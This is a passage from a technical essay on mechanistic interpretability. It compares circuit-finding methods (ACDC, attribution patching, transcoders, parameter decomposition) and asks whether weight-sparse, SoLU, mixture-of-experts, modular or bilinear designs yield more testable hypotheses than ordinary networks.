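| Connections into | Number |
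|---|---|
| Attention heads | 31,320 |
| MLPs | 1,014 |
| Final output | 157 |
| Total | 32,491 |

ACDC may therefore need more than 32,000 forward passes (runs of the network from input to output) for one task. At a tenth of a second each, they would take about 54 minutes. A network with ten times as many components would have about a hundred times as many connections, and each pass would take longer.

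Attribution patching avoids this by estimating every effect at once. It needs a forward pass on the clean prompt, another on the corrupted prompt, and a backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the output is to a small change at each point in the network. The estimate for a connection is

effect ≈ (corrupted signal − clean signal) × sensitivity of the output to that signal

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes, however many connections there are. For GPT-2 small, that is roughly 8,000 times less compute than testing each connection.

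The estimate is exact only if the output changes in proportion to the signal. The toy network that computes how far apart a and b are shows what can go wrong. It adds ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). Suppose that the clean input is (7, 1) and the corrupted one is (1, 7):

| Signal replaced | Clean value | Corrupted value | Real change in output | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to neuron 1 | 6 | −6 | −6 | −12 |
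| Input to neuron 2 | −6 | 6 | +6 | 0 |

Neuron 2 is off for the clean input, so a tiny change to its input has no effect, and the estimate wrongly makes the neuron look irrelevant. Later versions of the method average the sensitivity over several points between the clean and corrupted values. For both neurons here, the average is one half, which gives the correct answers. Researchers can also use the quick estimate to discard most connections and then patch the rest one by one.

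ACDC can also wrongly leave a backup component out of the final circuit. When either of two components is enough for the task, it discards the first one it tests and keeps the second.

On a task where GPT-2 small completes a range of years, Conmy and colleagues' program kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The program saved real labour, but it returned only the list of connections, while the earlier researchers had also worked out what the components did. A person had to choose the task, and someone would still have to propose what each component contributes.

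### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Combining localisation with feature descriptions partly solves this problem, because each feature in the resulting circuit has a description. The usual tool is a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input using a small number of active features. It can therefore replace the MLP, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input. The features of a cross-layer transcoder can also help predict the outputs of later MLPs.

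In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at its output for a single prompt. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoder features, held the attention patterns at the values they had for that prompt, and added correction terms for whatever the transcoders got wrong. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones:

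contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

For example, an earlier feature with activation 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3. A program calculates all the contributions and removes the small ones.

In a companion study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to features that favour the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph comes close to a full mechanistic hypothesis, since it shows what each part represents, how the parts combine, and what an intervention should do. But Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the attention patterns are fixed,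 a graph also can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, which was the central question for indirect objects.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a more general gap in attribution graphs, which record how much one part of a network influenced another on one prompt but not the function that connects them. The graph alone is therefore not enough to calculate the network's output. For example, a contribution of 3 could come from a part that always adds 3 or from one that adds 3 only when some other part is active, and these two hypotheses make different predictions for prompts where that other part is inactive.

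Programs can now build, prune and label these graphs. People still do most of the interpretation, which involves deciding which features belong together, following the important paths and describing the procedure those paths carry out. Bushnaq and colleagues traced their own graphs by hand and left automating this to future work. Some researchers propose giving graph-building programs to interpretability agents, which are language models that run their own experiments.

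### Taking the weights apart

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders describe activations, which are the results of a network's computation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that such methods can identify what was active and what effect it had, but don't divide the model itself into reusable mechanisms. Parameter decomposition tries to do this by writing the trained weights as a sum of simpler parts. Sparse training forces a network to use few connections, while parameter decomposition looks for similar simplicity in a network already trained without that constraint.

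Here is an invented weight matrix with two inputs and two outputs, written as the sum of two parts:

```
 3  -1       1   1       2  -2
 1   3   =   2   2   +  -1   1
```

Suppose the two inputs are always either equal or opposite. For equal inputs, such as (3, 3), the second part gives (0, 0), so removing it changes nothing. For opposite inputs, such as (3, −3), the first part gives (0, 0). The matrix therefore contains two mechanisms that the network uses on different inputs. Pruning single weights wouldn't separate them, because all four weights take part in both.

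Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the earliest of these methods, came out in 2025. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), it looks for simple parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. It estimates which parts matter most for an input, adds up only those, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. But each part can be as large as the network, so 10,000 parts of a model with 67 million weights would require storing 670 billion numbers.

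The stochastic version uses smaller parts, each belonging to a single weight matrix. Each part reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction. In a 768 by 3,072 matrix, specifying a part takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. A second network learns to predict which parts the original network needs for each token. To check a prediction, the training program removes random amounts of the supposedly unneeded parts and penalises any change in the output.

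In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended this to a complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Their method also searches for the most damaging way to remove the unneeded parts, and it penalizes parts that do several jobs. About 10,000 parts were ever active, and each token needed 205 of them on average, or about 2%.

Giving the method more capacity barely changed the number of parts it found, whereas transcoders kept producing more features as they grew. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as a sign that the parts reflect the network's own structure. The parts also spanned multiple attention heads. One pair made several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens, and removing the pair's query part sharply reduced that attention. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis about indirect objects assigned each role to whole heads, but this result suggests that heads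 may not always be the right units.

The decomposition is far from exact. The original network's loss is 2.71, and with only the needed parts switched on it rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff Bushnaq and colleagues used to count a part as needed. The original network reached that level about a tenth of the way through its training. A longer search for damaging removals also made the decomposition fail completely, so some parts that it marks as unneeded do matter in certain combinations.

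One of their examples allows a rough comparison with sparse training. After the text `< u`, the network assigns a probability of about 12% to closing the bracket with `>`, and the graph for that single prediction has 162 parts. Gao and colleagues' hypothesis about closing strings has twelve nodes and covers the whole task. The tasks, networks and units all differ, and Gao and colleagues chose their circuit for its simplicity and tidied it by hand. Even so, a person could check twelve nodes in a day, but not easily 162. If ordinary networks use this many parts for small jobs, decomposing them won't produce hypotheses small enough to draw on a whiteboard, and machines will have to handle the complexity.

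Bushnaq and colleagues also used a hypothesis to change the network. They found a part that was active mainly at the start of emoticons such as `:)`, and they rewrote what it adds to the residual stream so that the network would finish emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, which supports their reading of that part. But ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples got the same result with fewer side effects. They also say they deliberately chose an easy case.

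After decomposing a network, researchers still have to explain what each part does and how the parts interact. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label the parts, and some of the labels were wrong. Explaining the interactions is harder, because parts can combine in complicated ways inside an MLP's nonlinear function. Their preliminary experiments suggest that the interactions may be simpler than the worst case, but they haven't yet turned any of the network's behaviours into a procedure that runs without the network.

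### Comparing several hypotheses

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda that Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford published in January 2026, starts by setting out rival hypotheses and looking for an experiment that would tell them apart. None of the methods above does this. The first three of the agenda's eight research questions are about generating hypotheses, locating the components involved and testing the hypotheses. Generation comes first because where to look depends on what the researcher suspects.

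In Barez's example, a doctor asks why a medical model advised against surgery for a 72-year-old. One neuron is active for this patient, and a description like those of Bills and colleagues might call it an age detector. But it might detect medical risk, or any number above 50. Someone who removed it to stop the model discriminating by age could also remove its ability to judge risk. The system Barez proposes would list such possibilities and create patients for whom they disagree:

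| Patient | If the neuron detects age | If it detects risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, with many risk factors | Inactive | Active |
| Elderly, with few risk factors | Active | Inactive |

If the neuron is inactive for both patients, it may require old age and high risk together. The system would then revise the list and keep testing until one hypothesis predicted the neuron's behaviour on varied inputs.

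Comparing descriptions is better than scoring one by itself. In the "stop" example, the broad description got a high score when the test words happened not to include "bus stop". A system comparing it with the narrower description would look for that phrase, because the two descriptions lead to different predictions for it.

The agenda is a plan without results, though, and its least developed step, proposing candidate mechanisms, is the one Casper considered most difficult. It calls for several candidates at different levels of abstraction but gives no method for producing them beyond asking a language model. One of its four candidates for the surgery case is that several factors combined, which is too vague for an experiment to refute. Testing can eliminate wrong candidates, but if the list doesn't include the right one, any candidate that remains will also be wrong.

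Barez proposes to measure this directly by checking how often the list includes the true mechanism in artificial cases where researchers already know it. Compiled networks such as Tracr's could supply those cases, but success on them might not carry over to ordinarily trained networks, as with learned decompilers.

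## Whether designed networks yield more hypotheses that hold up

Nobody knows a language model's full mechanism, except in artificial test cases like the ones Barez proposes. Researchers therefore run the same automatic method on a designed network and an ordinary one, and count how many of the resulting descriptions pass a test for each network.

A count of the hypotheses that hold up can mislead if the two networks get different interpreters or one gets more attempts, because the difference may then have nothing to do with design. The networks should also be equally capable, since a network that always predicted the most common word would be easy to explain but useless. The scoring has to use text that the method didn't see when it wrote the descriptions. The result should include everything the method failed to describe, preferably weighted by how much it matters.

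No published comparison meets all of these conditions. The closest is a July 2026 study by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, who had a language model describe single weights in two weight-sparse networks and two dense ones.

### From a weight to a description

In a progress note on Neuronpedia, a website for sharing interpretability results, they set themselves a concrete target: a pattern or Python function that correctly predicts when a weight matters. Their program samples nonzero weights uniformly from a network's MLP layers. For each one, it runs the network on the same text twice, once normally and once with that weight set to zero, and compares the two predictions at every token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

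KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the intact network gives each possible next token, and q is the probability after the ablation. If there are only two possible tokens and the ablation changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09. If the ablation doesn't change the predictions, the divergence is 0.

The program ranks the tokens by divergence and keeps the highest ones until they account for 90% of the total divergence. It shows these tokens to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, with up to eight tokens of context on each side. The model writes a one-line description and a Python function that returns true or false for each token. For example, one weight in OpenAI's sparse network matters at the words "import" and "from", and its function checks for those two words. The program collects 100 such functions per weight and keeps the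 one with the best score.

To score a function, the program zeroes the weight everywhere and then restores it only at the tokens where the function is true:

recovery = 1 − (loss after restoring − normal loss) / (loss with the weight zeroed everywhere − normal loss)

It then restores the weight only where the function is false and uses the same formula to compute the inverse. A good function has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight passes if the score is at least 0.75 and the function is true for no more than half of all tokens.

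Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 and zeroing the weight everywhere raises it to 2.3404. If restoring the weight where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.75. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3403, the inverse is 0.25, and the weight just passes.

All of this could still describe quirks of one sample of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore cut each body of text into twelve slices. They used one to write and choose the function, another for a single check on new text, and the other ten for a stricter test. To pass the stricter test, the average score had to reach 0.75 and be clearly higher than chance would explain, given its variation across slices.

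### Four networks compared

One of the sparse networks is OpenAI's, which Gao and colleagues trained on Python with about 99% of its weights at zero. Jacob Drori trained the other sparse network and a dense counterpart on simple stories for the replication *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The dense counterpart has the same architecture but no limit on nonzero weights. The last network, Pythia-70m, is a small dense language model trained on a wide mixture of text. The figures are the percentages of sampled nonzero weights that pass.

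| Network | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse network | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse network | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense network | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the version for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, used the middle column in its abstract, which gave yields of 17–35% for sparse networks and 5–9% for dense ones. The sparse yield is about 2 (17/9) to 7 (35/5) times the dense one, depending on which networks are compared. In the later version, the weights only "appear" interpretable, and the main results come from the strict test. The new abstract gives a range of 12–31%, which doesn't match any column of the table.

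The smaller ratio deserves more attention because it comes from Drori's pair, whereas the factor of 7 compares a network trained on Python with one trained on general text, and Python may be easier to describe. On the strict test, the ratio within the pair grows from 1.9 to 6.4, since most of the dense network's passing descriptions worked on one slice and failed on others. But the 6.4 is imprecise, because the 1.5% it depends on has a standard error of 0.6 points. Even in OpenAI's network, more than half of the weights that passed on a single new slice fail the strict test.

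Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also checked how much the variation in scores between weights depended on the choice of text. In the sparse networks, 85–90% of the variation persisted across slices of text, compared with 47% in Pythia. A high score in a sparse network therefore usually reflects the weight itself, while a high score in Pythia is about as likely to reflect the choice of text.

Yields for the same network differed by up to 30 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o replaced Gemini as the interpreter, with stronger models doing better. That difference is larger than the gap between the sparse and dense networks. However, the four networks ranked in the same order for every interpreter, passing score and number of candidate functions tested. Better interpreters and better networks both raise the yield, so they can be used together.

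### How fair the comparison is

The study uses the same method throughout and scores it on new text, but it doesn't show that the networks are equally capable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report losses only for the sparse networks. Drori's dense network has about fifty times as many nonzero weights as its sparse counterpart, and Gao and colleagues found that networks with more nonzero weights predict better. If the dense network has learned more, that alone could make its weights harder to describe.

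The study also compares only one matched pair of networks. Its standard errors come from sampling weights and text, so they don't cover variation from retraining both networks from new random starting values.

A more basic problem is that single weights may be a bad unit for describing a dense network. When thousands of weights contribute to the same computation, zeroing one hardly changes the loss, and the test then divides one tiny number by another. In the sparse networks, many weights raise the loss by at least 0.0001 when zeroed, and about a quarter of these pass the strict test. Drori's dense network has very few weights with effects that large, and the Pythia sample had none. The study therefore shows that sparse training makes individual weights worth describing, but not that a sparse network is easier to describe than a dense one when each is divided into the parts that suit it best.

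The natural parts to use for the dense network would be like those Bushnaq and colleagues get by decomposing the weights after training. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim present their method as a tool to develop now and apply to dense models once someone finds the right parts for them. A comparison with decomposed parts would have been a harder test for sparse training, and is the obvious next test to run.

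The test can also pass descriptions that are too broad. Suppose that a weight matters only at "import" and "from", which make up 1% of the text, and a function returns true for every lower-case word, or 40% of the text. Restoring the weight at all those words recovers its whole effect, because restoring it at the other lower-case words has no effect. The recovery is 1, the inverse is 0, and the function passes. This is the same as the "stop" problem with neuron descriptions. The inverse was meant to catch such functions, but when a weight's effects at different tokens are additive, the inverse always equals 1 minus the recovery and so adds no information. In the study's worked examples, the two do sum to almost exactly 1. Only the limit of half the text excludes the broadest functions.

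That leniency applies to all four networks, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. But it means a weight passes if most of its effect falls on less than half of the text and a short rule can pick out that part.

### What remains unexplained

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of weights in the sparse networks have an explanation if the count includes weights fixed at zero, which do nothing. This is true but unhelpful, since a network with all its weights at zero would score 100%. Counting the weights that remain unexplained is more useful. The table below assumes that each of Drori's networks has a million weights and that the strict yields hold for all of them.

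| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Described | 1,920 | 15,000 |
| Not described | 18,080 | 985,000 |

The dense network would give almost eight times as many successful descriptions because it has so many more weights, but it would also leave about 54 times as many weights unexplained. The number of unexplained weights is the better measure for someone who wants to understand a whole network. Even in the sparse network, though, nine in ten of the working weights have no description that passes.

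Some of those weights probably do have a clear role that the method can't express. Nearly all the functions check a single token, or a token and its neighbour. None tracks anything over a whole prompt, such as whether a string is still open, and Python code can't easily check whether a phrase refers to a person. For one weight from the string-closing circuit, the best function scored −0.98 when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim allowed functions to use only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when functions could also use the eight tokens before it.

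### When a weight matters and what it does

A description could score perfectly and still omit most of a mechanistic hypothesis. The function for "import" and "from" predicts where removing the weight will change the output, but not how the output will change or which other weights take part. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their descriptions cover when a weight is active, not what it computes.

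Combining several descriptions gets closer to a mechanism. One neuron in Drori's sparse network responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", and a neuron-level description would probably stop there. The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights, and Drori examined the 20 with the largest peak effects. Six raise its activation at speech verbs. Three lower it at verbs of thinking such as "believed", and one lowers it at "would" and "could". Seven respond to commas and full stops, and the last three to particular words or patterns. The neuron therefore separates speech from thought partly through inputs that lower its activation, which a list of the texts that activate it could not show.

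But the method automatically described only single weights. The researchers had to group them and explain how they work together, and not every weight in the group passed. The weight for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27. The researchers kept it because its description fits those of its neighbours. That is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but it doesn't do much to confirm it.

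### Softmax linear units

Researchers had measured the effect of a design on hypotheses once before, with people in place of a language model. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic changed the function that an MLP applies to its neurons. Most transformers of the time used GELU, which is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x) and treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

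SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax divides each neuron's exponential by the sum of all of them, so a neuron with a much larger value than the others gets a share close to 1. Multiplying each neuron's value by its share turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. Elhage and colleagues hoped this would lead training to give each feature its own neuron.

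SoLU alone made neurons look much more readable, but the networks performed as if they were 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after SoLU restored their performance. Networks of up to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary ones between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%. The SoLU and ordinary networks are therefore much more closely matched in capability than the networks with sparse and dense weights.

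To measure readability, some of the researchers looked at 60 neurons from a SoLU network and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five network sizes, without knowing which network a neuron came from. For each neuron, they saw around 20 passages that strongly activated it and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In networks of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons seemed interpretable in the ordinary networks and about 60% in the SoLU networks. In the largest networks, with 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which chance could easily produce.

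The design of this test supports Casper's complaint about evaluation by intuition. The evaluators saw passages that activated the neuron, but hardly any in which their rule applied and the neuron did not activate. A neuron that responds to "left" only in descriptions of the body could therefore pass as a detector for "left". Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this problem, and in a later note they were more pessimistic. Strong activations had turned out to be a poor guide to what a neuron does the rest of the time, especially when a design favours clean strong activations. They now think the measure is probably a bad way to choose architectures.

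They also found that the extra normalisation may let hidden features back in. Layer normalisation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so it enlarges whatever SoLU has shrunk. Take one feature that uses a single neuron and another that is spread over four:

| Stage | One neuron | Spread over four |
|---|---|---|
| Before SoLU | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| After SoLU | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) |
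| After normalisation | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

In the activations after SoLU, a feature concentrated in one neuron is strong, while a feature spread across many neurons is almost invisible. Normalisation then restores the spread-out feature to full strength before later layers receive it. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Many more of its weak activations were unrelated to either word after normalisation than before. This is only suggestive, because he knew which stage the examples came from.

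SoLU raised the share of neurons that people could describe, but it may also have moved other features to places that nobody examined. A comparison of yields that only counts successful descriptions would miss any such loss. A test could detect it by replacing the layer's real output with the output that the descriptions predict.

### Specialised experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers adopted the design because it performs like a large network but uses only as much compute as a smaller one. It may also reduce superposition. Features that belong to different experts can't interfere with each other unless the router picks both experts, so there is less reason to crowd several features into one neuron.

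Some researchers have built mixture-of-experts models to be readable. Park and colleagues' Monet (2025) has 262,144 experts per layer. It assembles each expert from two halves and stores 512 versions of each half (512 × 512 = 262,144), which keeps the number of weights manageable. With so many experts, each can cover a very narrow topic. Yang and colleagues' MoE-X (2025) keeps few neurons active within each expert and routes inputs preferentially to the experts whose activations will be sparsest.

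Ordinary mixture-of-experts models may already have some of the same advantages. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared twelve models, some mixture-of-experts and some dense, on 58 concepts such as parts of speech and features of computer code. They trained probes to detect each concept from the activations of only k neurons. A concept that can be detected from one neuron probably has a neuron of its own, while one that takes 64 is spread across the network.

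Probes on experts often did almost as well with one neuron as with more, while single-neuron probes on dense models did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses seven billion. Models that send each token to a smaller share of their experts also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts for each token, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral, which uses 25%.

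The method probably exaggerates the difference. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues compared the best layer of a dense model with the best expert in any layer of a mixture-of-experts model. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so it had 1,024 chances of a good result, while the related dense model had 32. The researchers also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If 90% of those tokens are examples of the concept, a probe that labels every token as an example gets an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. Rebalancing the tokens for every expert would remove this second advantage.

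Herbst and colleagues then described each expert as a whole. A router can select an expert that contributes almost nothing, so they looked for text where the expert's output had a large effect on the model's prediction. They used language models to write and score labels for hundreds of experts, and concluded that most do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects like biology or in particular tokens.

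*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), an analysis with sparse autoencoders, supports the same conclusion. It matched about a million features per layer with the experts that dominate them, and in every layer more than half of the features had exactly one dominant expert.

Labelling an expert takes much less work than labelling its neurons, and the experts are already separate units in the model. But an expert has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and a label like "closes brackets in LaTeX" doesn't explain how it computes that a bracket is due. Gao and colleagues' circuit for nested lists does explain that computation, down to an averaging step that can go wrong. The labels would be most useful for finding which small MLP to analyse.

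### Training for separate modules

An expert is one kind of module, and engineers can also encourage modules in an ordinary network. The simplest way is to divide the neurons into groups and add a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = task loss + c × sum of the absolute weights between groups

In 2024, Satvik Golechha and colleagues trained small image classifiers with a penalty on interaction between groups of neurons. If the penalty is high enough, training removes most connections between groups, so each group computes almost independently. The researchers reported that different groups came to handle different image classes and that the circuits for each class were smaller.

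Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, built the separation into the architecture instead. They split the residual stream in two, so that attention heads write only to one part and MLPs only to the other. They also restricted how heads mix their contents. In the strictest version, heads exchange no content when they write to the stream. In the version they recommend, a single number controls how much each head passes to each other head. With six heads, each matrix needs 36 numbers, which a person can read as a table, while a full matrix has about 266,000.

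| How heads mix | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Freely, as in an ordinary transformer | 2.42 | |
| One number per pair of heads | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Not at all in attention, freely in the MLPs | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Not at all | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The drop in performance looks small, but the table understates it because all four versions use the split stream, which itself raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67 in a separate comparison. The networks are also very small, with fewer than 30 million parameters, and were trained on school materials.

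To show that the two streams have different functions, Kerce and Fox removed each in turn. Removing the stream that attention writes to raised the loss by 36%, and removing the other raised it by 9.5%. Filling the first stream with random word encodings raised the loss by 28%, less than removing it did. Kerce and Fox nevertheless write that the random encodings did more damage, and conclude that the network relies on what it has learned to store in that stream.

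Kerce and Fox also multiplied the attention scores by up to 16, which makes each head attend almost entirely to one token. The loss rose by 16–27%, and they took the fact that the networks still worked as a sign that they run discrete algorithms like Friedman and colleagues' programs. This is weak evidence, because many heads in ordinary networks also attend mostly to one token. None of these experiments tests whether a human or a machine can describe the modules correctly, and cleanly separated modules can each be as hard to understand as before.

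### Layers that need no data

All the methods above depend on a sample of text. If a component does something important only on rare inputs, the sample may not include those inputs. Bilinear layers avoid this problem because researchers can analyse them from the weights alone.

A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its input, with no other nonlinear function:

output = (Wx + b) × (Vx + c)

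Lee Sharkey proposed these layers as a more interpretable kind of MLP. An ordinary neuron switches on or off depending on the input, so its effect is different on different text. A bilinear layer follows one formula for every input. If W adds two inputs and V subtracts them, a neuron computes

(x₁ + x₂) × (x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

and this holds whatever x₁ and x₂ are. In general, leaving out the constants b and c, each output is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and a symmetric table of numbers gives the weight of each pair. Mathematicians have a standard way to break such a table into independent directions, called an eigendecomposition. It rewrites the output as

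output = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

where each v is a direction in the input and each λ gives its importance. For example, x₁x₂ becomes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². If a few values of λ are much larger than the rest, a few directions describe almost everything the output does.

Pearce and colleagues found in 2024 that these directions were often interpretable in trained networks. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) reports that the researchers also used the tables to find circuits. The main obstacle, according to the survey, is that the language models in use have other kinds of MLP, so anyone who wants bilinear layers has to train a model from scratch.

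Researchers disagree somewhat about what such a model would give up. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the idea to attention, replacing softmax with a product of two simpler attention patterns, and cites work in which complete bilinear transformers perform about as well as standard ones on language. But *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers sometimes perform worse and need more data than the best current designs. It proposes a modified activation function meant to close the gap and keep the weights readable.

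An exact formula still has to be interpreted before it yields a hypothesis. With 768 inputs, each output has 295,296 possible pairs, so the method depends on only a few directions mattering. In a first layer that reads pixels or words directly, a person can look at a direction and see what it picks out. In later layers the inputs are unexplained activations, and someone has to find out what they represent, usually by going back to data. Bilinear layers could remove one source of false hypotheses, the unrepresentative sample, but we don't yet know how many correct hypotheses a machine could produce from them.

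### An experiment that could settle it

The percentages from these studies can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. The weight study counts functions that predict when a weight matters, the SoLU test counts neurons that suggest a rule to a person, and the expert study measures how well single neurons detect chosen concepts.

A decisive experiment would train every design, along with ordinary dense networks, on the same text to the same loss. Designs that learn less efficiently would need more compute or more weights, and researchers should report how much more. The experiment would also train several networks of each kind from different starting values, since a difference between two single networks could be due to chance in training.

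The comparison should include dense networks both as trained and after being decomposed into the best parts that current methods can find. Sparse weights already do better than raw dense weights. If they also did better than the decomposed parts, there would be a strong case for designing networks to be readable. Otherwise, researchers could get the same benefit from models already in use.

One interpreter would then propose hypotheses for all of them, with the same number of attempts for each. Each hypothesis would have to predict when a part matters and how the output changes when an experimenter alters that part. Half of the test cases should be near misses, such as "bus stop" for a part that supposedly detects "don't stop", so that broad descriptions fail. Shuffling the descriptions between parts would show how often a wrong one passes by luck.

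The final score should cover the whole network and not only the parts with good descriptions. One way is to extend Bills and colleagues' ablation score from single neurons to every part at once, with averages wherever there is no hypothesis:

share explained = 1 − (loss with predictions − normal loss) / (loss with averages everywhere − normal loss)

Suppose a network's normal loss is 2.5, using averages everywhere raises it to 6.5, and using the hypotheses' predictions instead gives 4.5. The hypotheses then explain half of the network's performance. Features that a design has hidden would lower this score, because no hypothesis would predict them.

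Most of what this comparison needs already exists. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have an automatic pipeline, Drori has published code for training sparse networks, and Bushnaq and colleagues have decomposed a language model about the size of Pythia-70m. If the yields were 5% and 10%, sampling 1,000 components from each network would give a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points for the difference. The hardest part to build is an interpreter that can describe both what a component does and when it matters.

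## Whether a readable circuit describes what the network computes

A program that searches for the smallest circuit able to do a task may return one that the network doesn't use, because the search can remove anything that interferes with the circuit. Suppose a network has two neurons, Y and Z, which are both 1 after a female name and −1 after a male one, and its answer depends on

score = Y − Z

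The score is always 0, so the answer never depends on the name's gender. But if a pruning program fixes Z at its average, which is 0 when half the names are female, the score becomes 1 for female names and −1 for male ones. The program has then found a one-neuron circuit that does the task perfectly, although the full network can't do it at all. A person could understand this circuit at a glance, and an automatic interpreter would probably label it correctly.

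### Working circuits in random networks

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) showed in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* that selecting weights without changing them can achieve a lot in image classifiers. They gave each network fixed random weights and assigned every weight a score. The network used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Training adjusted all the scores, including those of unused weights, so a weight could return if it would have helped.

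On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a subnetwork with 20.6 million random weights (30% of those in a large network) classified 73.3% of the test photographs correctly. An ordinary network with 21.8 million weights reached the same accuracy after normal training.

Such subnetworks exist because there are so many to choose from. If each of S subnetworks works with probability q, and they are independent, the chance that none works is

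(1 − q)^S

A network with forty weights has 2⁴⁰ subnetworks, or about 1.1 trillion. Even if only one in a billion worked, there would be about 1,100 of them. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proves that, for any target network with weights of limited size, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork about as accurate as the target.

Casper used the work on random networks to argue that a pruned subnetwork may perform a task only "in a frivolous sense", and he didn't expect such a subnetwork to generalise. When a reader asked why not, he conceded that it might, but said his point was that a subnetwork that does something in isolation may not do it inside the whole network. This argument is better than the one about generalisation, since Ramanujan and colleagues' subnetworks did work on new photographs.

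The comparison with weight-sparse circuits has limits. Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results when they kept 30–70% of the weights, and poor results when they kept very few. They also removed single weights, whereas Gao and colleagues remove whole nodes. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* proves a weaker guarantee for removing whole neurons. In a network with one hidden layer, the pruned network is guaranteed only to match the best classifier that keeps its hidden neurons random and learns how to combine them. A very small circuit made of whole nodes is therefore less likely to be an accident of selection.

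One commenter made a similar objection with an analogy. Anyone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but a screw's shape still tells us something about its purpose. It does, but how much it tells us depends on how many pieces were searched. Researchers can check how much a circuit's structure tells us by running the same search on a task that the network has no reason to do.

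### A replication on simple stories

Drori ran this check in February 2026 as part of the replication for the Anthropic Fellows Program. Drori pruned the sparse and dense networks for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a simplified version of the indirect-object task, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse networks had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the sparse networks did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found four signs that they were wrong.

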